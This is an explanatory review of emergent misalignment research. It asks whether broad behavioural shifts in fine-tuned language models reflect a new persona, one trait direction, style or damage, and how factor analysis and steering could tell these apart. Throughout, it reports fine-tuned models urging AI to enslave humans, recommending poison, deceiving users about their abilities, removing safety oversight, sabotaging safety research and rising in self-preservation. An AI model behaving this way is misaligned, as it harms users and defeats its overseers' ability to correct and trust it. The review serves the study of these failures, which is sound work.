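# When a cluster of behavioral shifts counts as a persona rather than one feature

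## Fine-tuned models that change in many ways at once

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developer first trains it to predict the next token in a very large body of text (pre-training), then trains it to act as an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests (post-training). Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt with a response, and training adjusts the model's weights to make that response more likely after that prompt.

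After fine-tuning on one narrow task, a model may also answer differently on health, politics or its own nature, and researchers often say that it has taken on a new persona. A persona in the full sense is a character that the model enacts, with many traits, beliefs and a self-conception that hold together across contexts. Changed test scores alone are weak evidence for such a strong claim, because a shift in tone or an increase in a single quantity inside the network could produce many of the same changes.

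### The insecure-code experiment

Much of the later work starts from an experiment that Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues published in February 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they adapted an existing dataset into 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant replies with code that contains a security vulnerability. Nothing in the data labels the code as insecure. They fine-tuned several models on these examples, including GPT-4o, which at the time powered most versions of ChatGPT. The training was light. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model* (title shortened), a post about a replication of the experiment, reports one pass through the data in batches of four, or 1,500 small updates.

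The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it said that AI should enslave humans. It suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who had had enough of her husband. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* also reports that the models recommended large doses of sleeping pills to a bored user and often named Hitler or Stalin when researchers asked about inspiring historical figures.

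The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set, according to Quanta Magazine. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect at lower rates, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when the researchers specifically asked for code. Models trained on only 500 distinct examples also showed little of the effect.

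Betley's group coined the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. It is the best-known case of a cluster, which here means a set of traits that changed together after one training run, whatever the cause. A trait is one behavioral tendency that researchers can score, such as harmfulness or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

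### What the control fine-tunes showed

A control fine-tune is a model trained the same way on matched harmless data. Betley's group trained one on the same prompts but with secure code in the responses, and The Decoder reports that it showed no misalignment. So neither fine-tuning in general nor training on many programming examples caused the misalignment in the insecure-code model.

In a second comparison, the researchers kept the insecure responses but rewrote the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The model trained on this data also showed no misalignment in testing. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, concluded that the intention behind the code matters, not only the code.

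The group also tested a "jailbroken" model, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often than the jailbroken one, yet it did worse on free-form questions, tests of deception and TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness. A loss of refusals therefore cannot fully explain the insecure-code model's behavior.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) corrected the educational result in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned a newer model, GPT-4.1, on the same educational data and found significant misalignment when test prompts included cues from training, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. This suggests that the innocent framing can confine the harmful behavior to certain contexts without preventing it, so a control model that appears aligned on the standard questions may still be misaligned in other contexts.

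The effect does not depend on code either. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI and then fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other domains, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. All of these models became broadly misaligned, while matched models trained on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

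### Where the percentages come from

Researchers give each answer to an LLM judge, a second language model that scores it against written instructions. The judge in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), for instance, rates code from 0 ("totally secure") to 100 ("totally insecure"), with instructions to ignore faults unrelated to security. The misalignment rate is the share of answers that score beyond a cutoff the researchers choose. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, researchers ask each question many times. Dubiński and colleagues collected 100 answers per question.

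Each of these choices affects the measured rate of misalignment. Wang and colleagues used 44 prompts and a stricter judge than Betley's, counting an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They also resampled incoherent answers and manually checked a sample of high-scoring answers from each model they called misaligned. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, asked 350 questions of an open model, Qwen 2.5 32B, fine-tuned on insecure code, and kept the most harmful of ten answers to each. Of the answers they kept, 65 percent were harmful. This does not contradict Betley's 5.9 percent, because the model, the questions and the counting rule all differ.

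### Looking inside the model

The judge's only input is text. Other evidence comes from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. At each layer, every token has an activation vector h, a long list of numbers.

A direction is a vector v in that same space along which some property increases or decreases. One way to find a direction for misalignment is to average the activations over misaligned answers and subtract the average over aligned answers. The dot product h·v then measures how strongly the property is present at a given token. This shows only a correlation, so to test whether the direction affects behavior, researchers steer the model by replacing h with h + αv while it writes. Here α sets the strength, and a negative α steers the opposite way. They can also remove the direction by subtracting the part of h that lies along v. Strong steering tends to ruin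 the text, so Wang and colleagues capped the strength at the point where 10 percent of answers became incoherent.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, finds candidate directions without anyone having to name a property first. It is a separate small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum,

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ,

in which b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and nearly all the amounts aᵢ are zero for any given token. Each unit of the autoencoder, with its amount and its direction, is an SAE latent. The one that Wang and colleagues trained for GPT-4o had 2.1 million of them.

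Researchers name a latent by reading the passages on which it is most active, so the name is an interpretation. For example, Wang and colleagues chose "toxic persona" for the latent that steered misalignment most strongly in GPT-4o, because it responds to the speech of morally questionable characters.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, gives the fullest persona-based explanation of why fine-tuning a model on insecure code could lead it to talk about enslaving humanity. It argues that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, because predicting a novel, a speech or a forum argument requires representing the people in it, including their goals and ways of talking. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with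 that character. On this account, one can predict what the system will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

Fine-tuning, on this account, supplies evidence about who the Assistant is. Given a prompt x and a response y, the question is what sort of character would say y in reply to x. Characters that would say it gain weight and the others lose it. In symbols, for a character c and training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ):

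P(c | data) ∝ P(c) × P(y₁ | x₁, c) × P(y₂ | x₂, c) × …

This is Bayes' rule, which is an idealized description of fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues think the strict view, that fine-tuning is only this kind of updating, is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

Betley's model was trained to slip unannounced vulnerabilities into code, which a competent and ethical programmer rarely does. Marks and colleagues list three kinds of character who might: a malicious one, a subversive one who sabotages users, and one who is generally sarcastic. An incompetent one might too. Training makes the model more likely to act as these characters, and so to show their other habits. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement for general readers, gives the same explanation for why training Claude, the company's own model, to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express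 a desire for world domination.

Training on insecure code can make a competent helper improbable without settling whether the model is acting as a malicious character or an incompetent one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model initially assigns 98 percent probability to a competent helper, 1 percent to a malicious character and 1 percent to an incompetent one. The helper writes vulnerable code 5 percent of the time, and each of the others does so 80 percent of the time. After three insecure examples, the helper's probability falls to about 1 percent, and the other two rise to about 49 percent each. Another thousand such examples would reduce the helper's probability to almost zero but leave the other two equally likely, since both predict the examples equally well. Only examples of behavior on which they differ can separate them.

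The same reasoning fits the educational control. A competent helper would also supply insecure code to a user who asks for it to teach a class, so these examples are only weak evidence that the model is not such a helper. The reasoning explains GPT-4.1's misalignment under educational cues less well. Marks and colleagues allow for this result, because they do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent character in every context. Training leaves a range of possible characters, and the prompt narrows it further.

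That allowance is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to test. Weckauff and colleagues point out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new persona will be, and some of their models gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned. If the theory allows for both a coherent character and a collection of habits that each appear only in certain contexts, it isn't enough to determine which of the two a given model has.

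### Three meanings of "persona"

Part of the trouble is the word, which researchers use for quite different things.

Marks and colleagues treat a persona as a simulated character with beliefs, goals and a personality, like a character in a novel. A reader who knows the character can guess what it would do in a new scene.

Wang and colleagues define a persona as a "consistent behavioral, epistemic and/or stylistic quality" of a model's responses that results from its training and context. Because of the "and/or", a consistent style is enough, so a model that gives the same advice as before but is sarcastic in every answer has a persona. Elsewhere in the paper, they interpret the toxic persona latent as a simulated character with consistent traits, which is a much stricter standard. Weckauff and colleagues also quote the broad definition, but then use "EM persona" for the whole pattern of outputs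 and self-reports that emergently misaligned models produce, which makes "persona" almost another name for the cluster.

The term "persona vector" uses "persona" in its narrowest sense. As Marks and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues (2025), each persona vector is a pattern in the activations that encodes a single trait, such as "evil", sycophancy or a propensity to hallucinate (to state invented things as fact). A model could move far along the sycophancy vector without changing in any other way.

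Under a looser definition, a paper can correctly report a new persona when only the tone of the answers or the strength of one trait has changed. Neither change would be a persona in the character sense. The insecure-code model could meet all three definitions or only the looser ones.

### What depends on the answer

Identifying what fine-tuning changed helps predict behavior that nobody has tested yet. If it produced a malicious character, the model's owner should expect deception and sabotage when the model gets access to real systems, including in domains far from the training data. If it produced an incompetent character, the owner should expect mistakes in medicine and arithmetic, but no hostility. If only the tone changed, the model's advice should be as sound as before.

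You can't tell from a standard misalignment score which behaviors fine-tuning has changed. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on their tests, and the model scored 0 percent on their main misalignment evaluation. But it deceived users about its abilities and removed safety oversight substantially more often than a control model that had not learned to cheat.

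Whether one direction carries the whole cluster also matters for repair, because if it does, removing it should restore the model's original behavior. Results so far are mixed. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the work by Wang and colleagues, reports that steering against the toxic persona latent almost completely suppressed misalignment in the insecure-code model but not in the model trained on bad legal advice. Either something else also causes misalignment in the second model, or the steering was too imprecise to remove the latent's effect. Steering was more successful in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), where steering single features brought misalignment rates back to near their original levels across four open-weight models. The paper also found that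 the structure or phrasing of the training responses plays an important role in causing the misalignment, which a purely character-based account would not predict.

More training, which looks like the easier fix, can leave some misalignment in place. OpenAI brought the insecure-code model's misalignment score to zero with only 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues trained insecure-code models on as many as 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. These models could pass the standard questions, but they still gave misaligned answers when a prompt asked for the reply as a Python string.

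## The rival explanations and what each predicts

Researchers have proposed several explanations of emergent misalignment but tested each one on different models with different training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that evidence like this can't settle which explanation is right. A fair comparison has to start from what each explanation predicts about the same cluster of behavioral shifts.

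### Six explanations of one cluster

The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning turned up one trait dimension. The model already had a direction for harmfulness, say, and training moved its activations along it. If Δᵢ is the change in trait i, then

Δᵢ = α × wᵢ,

where α is how far the activations moved and wᵢ is how strongly trait i depends on the direction. For a given model, only α differs from one training run to the next, so the traits always change in the same proportions.

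A style feature is a change in how the model says things (its tone, register or format) but not in its judgments or goals. A model that has become sarcastic might recommend sleeping pills as a joke. If the judge takes the joke literally, that one change in tone could raise the model's scores for harmfulness, dishonesty and hostility.

Another possible explanation is that the model copied surface statistics, meaning regularities of wording, format or topic in the training data, without representing any character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Activations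 also encode meaning, so this result shows that the harm depends on the training data, but not that the model copied surface statistics.

Experiments that hold the content fixed and change the format are better evidence. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, and misalignment fell by 52.5 percent on average. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on synthetic instruction-response pairs derived from the same documents did. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few aligned examples, but differences in response length explained most of the apparent recovery.

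Another possibility is that fine-tuning caused several independent changes. A model might become less likely to refuse and, separately, less accurate, and these changes would look like a cluster only because researchers measured them together. Domingues and colleagues scored eight behaviors in 104 fine-tuned models, made from eight original models and 13 datasets. They found 1,317 pairs of models with identical misalignment rates on the eight questions Betley's group used. In 68 percent of these pairs, at least one behavior differed by more than 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. This is only weak evidence against a single direction, because many pairs compare models made from different original models, in which the weights wᵢ need not match.

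The persona explanation is that fine-tuning changed which character the model enacts, and the traits changed together because they belong to that character. Wang and colleagues found some signs of this in o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. After it was trained with rewards for incorrect advice, its reasoning referred to characters other than ChatGPT, such as "AntiGPT" and an "edgy persona", on substantially more prompts than when it was rewarded for correct advice.

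Finally, fine-tuning may have damaged the model's ability to hold any character steady. Costa and Vicente (2026) propose this in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* because models fine-tuned on harmful data gave more extreme and less repeatable answers when playing assigned characters. They think this damage and a change of character can occur together, so evidence for one does not rule out the other.

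### The predictions side by side

The table lists what each explanation predicts on six kinds of test. If two explanations have the same letter in a column, they predict the same result, so that test can't distinguish between them. A held-out trait is one that wasn't used in the training or in forming the persona hypothesis.

| Explanation | Do the traits change together across contexts? | Does the cluster survive a rewrite of the answers in neutral prose? | How does the model describe itself? | What happens when researchers remove one direction? | What does the change in activations look like? | What happens to held-out traits? |
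|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trait dimension | Yes, in fixed proportions (A) | Yes (B) | With more of that trait, otherwise as before | The whole cluster disappears (C) | One dimension (D) | They change as far as they depend on the direction |
| Style feature | Yes, in fixed proportions (A) | No | In a new tone, with the same values | The whole cluster disappears (C) | A few style directions | Choices and actions stay the same |
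| Surface statistics | Only on prompts like the training data | Partly | As before, unless the question resembles the training data | The cluster shrinks only if the direction comes from similar data | Different for each dataset | They change only near the training data |
| Several independent changes | No | Some traits do | No clear prediction | One trait recovers, the others don't | Several dimensions (E) | No clear prediction |
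| Persona | Yes, in proportions that depend on the situation | Yes (B) | As the new character would | The whole cluster disappears, if the direction selects the character (C) | One dimension (D) or several (E) | They change as the character's would |
| Damage | Weakly, and repeated answers disagree | Yes (B) | Differently on each attempt | Most of the cluster remains | Characters become harder to tell apart | Errors increase in every role |

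Suppose training on insecure code increased a single harmfulness dimension. If dishonesty rises twice as much as hostility after one training run, the same ratio should hold after other runs on the same model, and on both medical and legal questions. The cluster should remain when the answers are rewritten in neutral prose, because the advice itself has changed. The model might describe itself as more harmful, but it should not acquire a new identity or new aims. Removing the direction should return every trait to its original level, and the activations should have moved along a single line. The change in a held-out trait should match its weight wᵢ, which researchers can measure beforehand by steering the original model.

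If the model instead enacts a malicious character who hides its aims, its traits should still change together, but by different amounts in different situations, because such a character lies only when lying is useful. People also vary by situation. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) reviews personality research in which one person's behavior varies more between situations than people vary from one another. So a persona's scores can vary between situations, but the variation must fit the character.

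The neutral rewrite should leave this cluster in place as well. Self-description is harder to interpret because a deceptive character may claim to be aligned. A model that gives harmful answers and calls itself safe could be enacting such a character or no particular character, so researchers need to decide beforehand which self-description would count against the hypothesis. Removing one direction should remove the whole cluster if that direction selects the character, but only part of it if several directions are involved. The hypothesis's most specific predictions are about held-out traits. For instance, this character should sabotage a task when nobody is watching but still do arithmetic correctly when it has nothing to gain from an error.

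The rows for one trait dimension and a persona share the letters B, C and D, so showing that one direction removes the whole cluster cannot distinguish between these two explanations. It is, however, strong evidence against several independent changes. Researchers can distinguish a trait dimension from a persona by examining how the proportions vary between situations, how the model describes itself, and what happens to held-out traits.

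### How one direction can select a character

These two explanations can also both be true, because they describe the model at different levels. A direction is part of the mechanism, and a character is a description of what the mechanism produces. Suppose that a model acts as a malicious character with probability p and as its usual Assistant otherwise, and that moving along one direction changes only p. The rate of behavior i in situation x is then

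rᵢ(x) = (1 − p) × aᵢ(x) + p × mᵢ(x),

where aᵢ(x) is the Assistant's rate and mᵢ(x) is the malicious character's rate. To take invented numbers, let the Assistant never lie, and let the malicious character lie 80 percent of the time when lying helps it and 10 percent of the time when it doesn't. Steering that raises p from 0 to 0.5 then raises the rate of lying to 40 percent in the first situation and 5 percent in the second. The direction explains why both rates rose, and the character explains why one rose eight times as much as the other.

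Some directions seem to affect a model's identity as well as single traits. Marks and colleagues describe work by Lu and colleagues on an "Assistant Axis", a direction that tracks how much a model acts like an AI assistant. Steering models away from the Assistant end appeared to make them "forget" that they were AI systems.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a switch in the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read the same response twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. The response was identical, so the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. He used these differences to extract a small set of directions for each of four unrelated subjects, including code. The four sets overlapped heavily. Adding the shared directions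 to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time, and removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero.

This is good evidence that a model can have a switch for broad misalignment before fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence that the switch selects a character with many traits, because the two descriptions differed mainly in one trait, recklessness. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, so the drop to zero may have happened partly because the model didn't learn the task. Nadaf tested only one model.

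### Does the character add anything?

Researchers still disagree about whether the character description adds anything once they have found the direction. A skeptic can accept the formula above and measure the rates mᵢ(x) one at a time, without assuming a malicious character. Costa and Vicente point out that even the "toxic persona" latent could reflect a new character or a failure to keep characters coherent.

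Li and colleagues tested the persona description by comparing fine-tuned models with the original models prompted to act evil. In four models fine-tuned on insecure code, harmfulness fell with distance from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.745. The average for the prompted models was −0.082. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona.

However, the results behind these averages vary widely between models. In Olmo 3.1, the correlation was almost the same with the evil prompt (−0.663) as after fine-tuning (−0.645), while in Gemma 3 the evil prompt gave +0.693. The comparison is therefore evidence against a character that is equally evil on every topic, but a narrower character could still fit.

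The direction also has problems. When Li and colleagues took a misalignment direction from an insecure-code model and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model's misalignment rose from 4.48 to 15.28 percent. Removing the medical model's own direction instead reduced it to 1.30 percent. A single direction can also combine several features. Marks and colleagues report that the persona vector for "evil" breaks down into finer ones for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

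Both descriptions can be made to fit almost any result after the fact, because a skeptic can adjust the weights and a supporter can adjust the character. The character is worth adding only if it predicts still unmeasured behavior better than the direction alone does.

### What makes a cluster a real kind

Philosophers and psychologists faced the same problem long before language models. The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that many natural kinds are "homeostatic property clusters", groups of properties that a common mechanism tends to keep together. Biological species are the standard example. Shared ancestry and interbreeding explain why tigers resemble one another, but no single feature is essential, so a tiger without stripes is still a tiger.

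Boyd's account suggests that a persona needs a common mechanism, so researchers should be able to change many of the traits by changing that mechanism. Finding similar directions in several models is not enough. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that this leaves open whether the same network components cause the behavior. It also cites work in which different tasks used heavily overlapping components, so overlap does not establish a shared function either. A single trait dimension would also meet Boyd's requirement, so a persona must meet further requirements.

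*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) proposes a test based on compression. Listing every dot in a grid of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits, but if the dots form regular bars, they can be described much more briefly as "ten black, ten white" and so on, with a list of exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. He applies this idea to beliefs and desires, which people attribute to one another mainly because it helps them predict what others will do.

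If a cluster is a persona, a short description of the character and its exceptions should replace a long table of scores and predict new entries in it. A name alone does not do this. Dennett labels his grids of dots A to F, but notes that a system with a name for every possible grid would need names that take as many bits as listing the dots. Likewise, "EM persona" compresses nothing if it is only another name for the cluster. A description such as "malicious, but careful to hide it" does compress the scores if there are few exceptions.

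In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955) use the term "construct" for a quality that no single test can define, such as anxiety. They argue that researchers must support a construct with a network of expected relationships. In their example, a test of proneness to anxiety correlates at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by students who know the person, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Its negligible correlations with social class and vocational aims make it unlikely that the test measures academic ambition instead.

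A persona hypothesis should specify what will stay the same as well as what will change. For instance, a malicious character should still do arithmetic accurately when it gains nothing from errors. Psychologists often skip this work. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few of them have measured construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

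In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking the measuring method by measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations. Scores for the same trait from two methods should correlate more strongly than scores for different traits from one method. Otherwise, the scores may mostly reflect the method.

This matters a lot when one LLM judge scores every trait, because one bad impression may lower all of its scores (the halo effect). So the last requirement is a second method that doesn't share the judge's weaknesses. For deception, researchers could compare the judge's scores with a count of statements that the model's own records contradict.

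### Thresholds and degrees

One objection is that any cutoff for these requirements would be a convention. Nobody can say exactly how many exceptions a character description may have, or how many traits a mechanism must control, for a cluster to count as a persona. Dennett's own grids run from clear bars to apparently random dots, with no natural point where the pattern ends.

The objection is right about the cutoff, but researchers can still measure the degree. A set of images by Tyler Millhouse, reproduced on the website Geometry Matters, shows a pattern under increasing noise. Each image takes up 65 kilobytes uncompressed. After compression, the six images take up 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes, from clearest to noisiest. You can tell from these sizes that the second image contains more of the pattern than the fifth, without deciding where the pattern stops being real.

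Researchers can report a persona by giving the share of held-out behavioral changes that the character predicts next to the share that one direction predicts. A developer deciding whether to release the model will still need a cutoff, which should depend on how much harm a wrong prediction could do.

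## Measuring whether traits move together across contexts

The simplest test of a suspected persona is whether its traits rise and fall together, including in settings unlike the one that first revealed the cluster. The test requires only the model's answers and a way to score them. If the traits vary independently, they are unlikely to belong to one character. Correlated traits are harder to interpret, because a single trait dimension and a pair of personas can produce the same correlations.

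### Setting up the measurement

Suppose a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice also seems hostile and dishonest. Researchers first have to choose which traits to score. They should leave out bad medical advice, because the fine-tuning increased it directly. They should include some traits that would change if the model had adopted a persona, such as deception about its abilities, and some that would stay the same, such as accuracy in arithmetic. If they score only bad behaviors, a general decline in quality will look like a persona.

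The test questions can also create a correlation between traits. A question about secretly taking over a company's servers measures both power-seeking and dishonesty, so the two scores will rise together whatever happened inside the model. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, dealt with this by scoring each trait's reference answers on the rubrics for all the other traits and replacing questions whose answers also differed on several unintended traits.

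Researchers should then measure every trait in the same set of contexts. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a standard personality questionnaire to four models and two agent systems under neutral conditions and again in 12 contexts, including a bar, a workplace and a recent divorce. On a conscientiousness scale with a maximum of 60, GPT-4o-mini typically dropped about 2 points in domestic and service settings. AutoGen, an agent framework running on the same model, dropped nearly 20 in several locations. The scores therefore reflect the whole system, including its prompts, so researchers must keep the prompts fixed when they compare an original model with a fine-tuned one. A questionnaire records only what a model reports about itself, and tasks are better evidence of what it does.

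Researchers should also include control fine-tunes, and should repeat each training run with several seeds (the numbers that fix random choices such as the order of the examples) to see how much the result varies by chance.

### Training runs, contexts or single answers

To calculate a correlation between hostility and dishonesty, researchers need many pairs of scores. The pairs can come from different training runs, contexts or answers, and the correlation measures something different in each case.

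| What the correlation runs over | One data point | What a positive correlation means |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | The average scores of one fine-tuned model | Training that makes a model more hostile also tends to make it more dishonest |
| Contexts | One model's average scores in one context | Situations that bring out hostility also bring out dishonesty |
| Single answers | The scores of one answer, among many to the same prompt | When the model is hostile, it also tends to be dishonest in that answer |

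Two traits can be positively correlated across training runs but negatively correlated across one model's answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that longer training raises the rates of hostile and false answers together, each from 0 to 20 percent, but no answer is ever both hostile and false. The correlation across training runs is 1, but across the last model's answers it is −0.25. Someone who computed only the first correlation would suspect a single cause, when the model may be switching between two kinds of bad answer.

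Pooling answers from before and after fine-tuning is a mistake, because any two traits whose averages both rose will correlate in the pooled answers, even if they are unrelated within each model.

### What one common factor predicts

Psychologists have studied correlations like these since 1904, when Charles Spearman introduced factor analysis to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The simplest version has one common factor. The score on trait i is

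xᵢ = λᵢz + εᵢ,

where z is the unobserved factor, the loading λᵢ is how strongly the trait depends on it, and εᵢ is everything else that affects the score. The model assumes that the ε terms are unrelated to z and to one another. If z has a variance of 1, then two traits have covariance

Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) = λᵢλⱼ,

because z is the only thing they share. If researchers also rescale each score to have a variance of 1, this covariance is the correlation rᵢⱼ.

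For four traits, r₁₂ × r₃₄ is the product of all four loadings, and so is r₁₃ × r₂₄. Therefore

r₁₂r₃₄ − r₁₃r₂₄ = 0.

Statisticians call this a tetrad difference. Four traits have three tetrad differences, and *Algebraic Factor Analysis* notes that all three are zero in a one-factor model.

Let the loadings be 0.9 for hostility, 0.8 for deception, 0.7 for power-seeking and 0.6 for sabotage. The correlations are then:

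| | Deception | Power-seeking | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Deception | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Power-seeking | | | 0.42 |

The three products are 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56. Each equals 0.3024, so every tetrad difference is zero.

If the tetrads are clearly different from zero, the traits have more than one common cause, or some pair shares something extra, such as test questions. Real tetrads are never exactly zero because every correlation contains sampling error. With 15 training runs, a true correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.2, so the tetrads are very imprecise.

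Tetrads of zero do not prove there is one factor, either. Spearman thought they did, but *Star graphs induce tetrad correlations* (2013) recounts how Heywood showed in 1931 that other conditions must also hold. For example, suppose hostility correlates at 0.8 with both deception and sabotage, which correlate at only 0.5 with each other. Hostility's squared loading on a single factor would have to be 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.28, which is impossible because a factor cannot explain more than 100% of a trait's variance.

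### Two personas produce the same correlations

Now suppose that no continuous dimension exists. The model answers as a malicious character with probability p and as the Assistant otherwise, and the traits are unrelated within each persona. Let c be 1 when the malicious character answers and 0 when the Assistant does. If aᵢ is the Assistant's average on trait i and dᵢ is the gap between the two personas' averages, the score is

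xᵢ = aᵢ + dᵢc + eᵢ,

where eᵢ is the variation within a persona. Two traits now share only c, which has variance p(1 − p). Their covariance is therefore

Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) = p(1 − p) × dᵢ × dⱼ.

This is again a product of one number per trait. Setting λᵢ = √(p(1 − p)) × dᵢ turns it into the one-factor formula, so all the tetrads are zero. With p = 0.5 and gaps of 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2 standard deviations, the two personas reproduce every correlation in the table above.

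*An introduction and tutorial to model-based clustering in education* (2023) explains that factor analysis assumes the hidden variable is a quantity, while latent profile analysis assumes it is a category. Choosing between them requires evidence other than the correlations. Finding one strong factor therefore does not show whether the model has one trait dimension or a second persona.

### Evidence that can separate them

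The distribution of scores contains more information than the correlations. Scores should form two humps if each answer comes from one of two personas, but should mostly fall near the middle if a single dimension varies smoothly.

If two personas are equally common and their scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the combined distribution has two humps only when the means are more than two standard deviations apart. In the example, the hostility means are 4.1 within-persona standard deviations apart, so the two humps are obvious. The sabotage means are only 1.5 apart, so sabotage would show a single hump. Adding the four scores together separates the personas more clearly, with a gap of 4.6, because the gaps add up faster than the noise does.

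Two humps in the scores can have more mundane causes. A judge may rarely give middle scores, or only half of the prompts may invite the behavior. Researchers should therefore look at repeated answers to the same prompt and use traits that can occur in degrees. Refusal is a poor choice because even a gradual change inside the model can produce a yes-or-no outcome.

Copies of the model saved partway through training provide another test. Individual answers should differ between the two cases, even though the trait averages rise in fixed proportions in both. Halfway through, a model that has moved along one dimension should give answers that are all somewhat hostile, while a model that has become more likely to act as a second persona should give some fully hostile answers and some normal ones. In the second case, the covariance between traits should also rise and then fall as the probability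 p of acting as the second persona increases, because it depends on p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at p = 0.1, 0.25 at p = 0.5, and 0.09 at p = 0.9. The covariance stays the same if training moves every answer along a dimension by the same amount.

A third persona can raise the rank of the covariances, which here means the number of factors needed to reproduce them. Suppose the model acts equally often as the Assistant, as a malicious character who is hostile and deceptive, and as an incompetent one who makes arithmetic errors and invents facts. Score each trait as 1 if the character has it and 0 if not. Hostility and deception then have a covariance of 2/9, as do arithmetic errors and invented facts, while each pair with one trait from each group has a covariance of −1/9. The first tetrad is (2/9)(2/9) − (−1/9)(−1/9) = 1/27, which is not zero, so one factor is no longer enough.

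In general, a mixture of K personas produces at most K − 1 factors, and fewer if some personas are only milder versions of others. A rank of two rules out a single dimension, but two separate trait dimensions would also produce it. Two humps show that the model switches between two states, but not whether either state is a character with beliefs and a self-conception.

### Spillover between 24 traits

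Hunter and colleagues have made the most systematic study so far of how training on one trait changes others. They raised each of 24 traits in turn and measured all 24, using Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (the model before post-training) and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Their methods included instructions in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded answers that a judge rated higher on the trait.

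Spillover is the change in one trait caused by training or steering another. In symbols,

S(A → B) = score on B after raising A − original score on B.

They transformed the judge's scores so that a spillover of 1 equals one standard deviation. Untrained traits changed about a quarter as much as the trained one (*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* applies a similar ratio to steering). Some changes are hard to guess. Averaged over the three models, fine-tuning on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, and fine-tuning a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10.

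Much of the spillover had little to do with the trained trait. Hunter and colleagues predicted each change from the average change in that trait when they trained the same model on other traits. For fine-tuning, these predictions had a Spearman correlation (a correlation between ranks) of 0.58 with the results. Qwen3.5-9B tended to claim sentience more, comply with more harmful requests and care less about the user, whichever trait they trained. Fine-tuning may have undone part of the model's post-training rather than created a selfish new character, since the model's average changes across the 24 traits correlated at 0.88 with how its base version differs from it.

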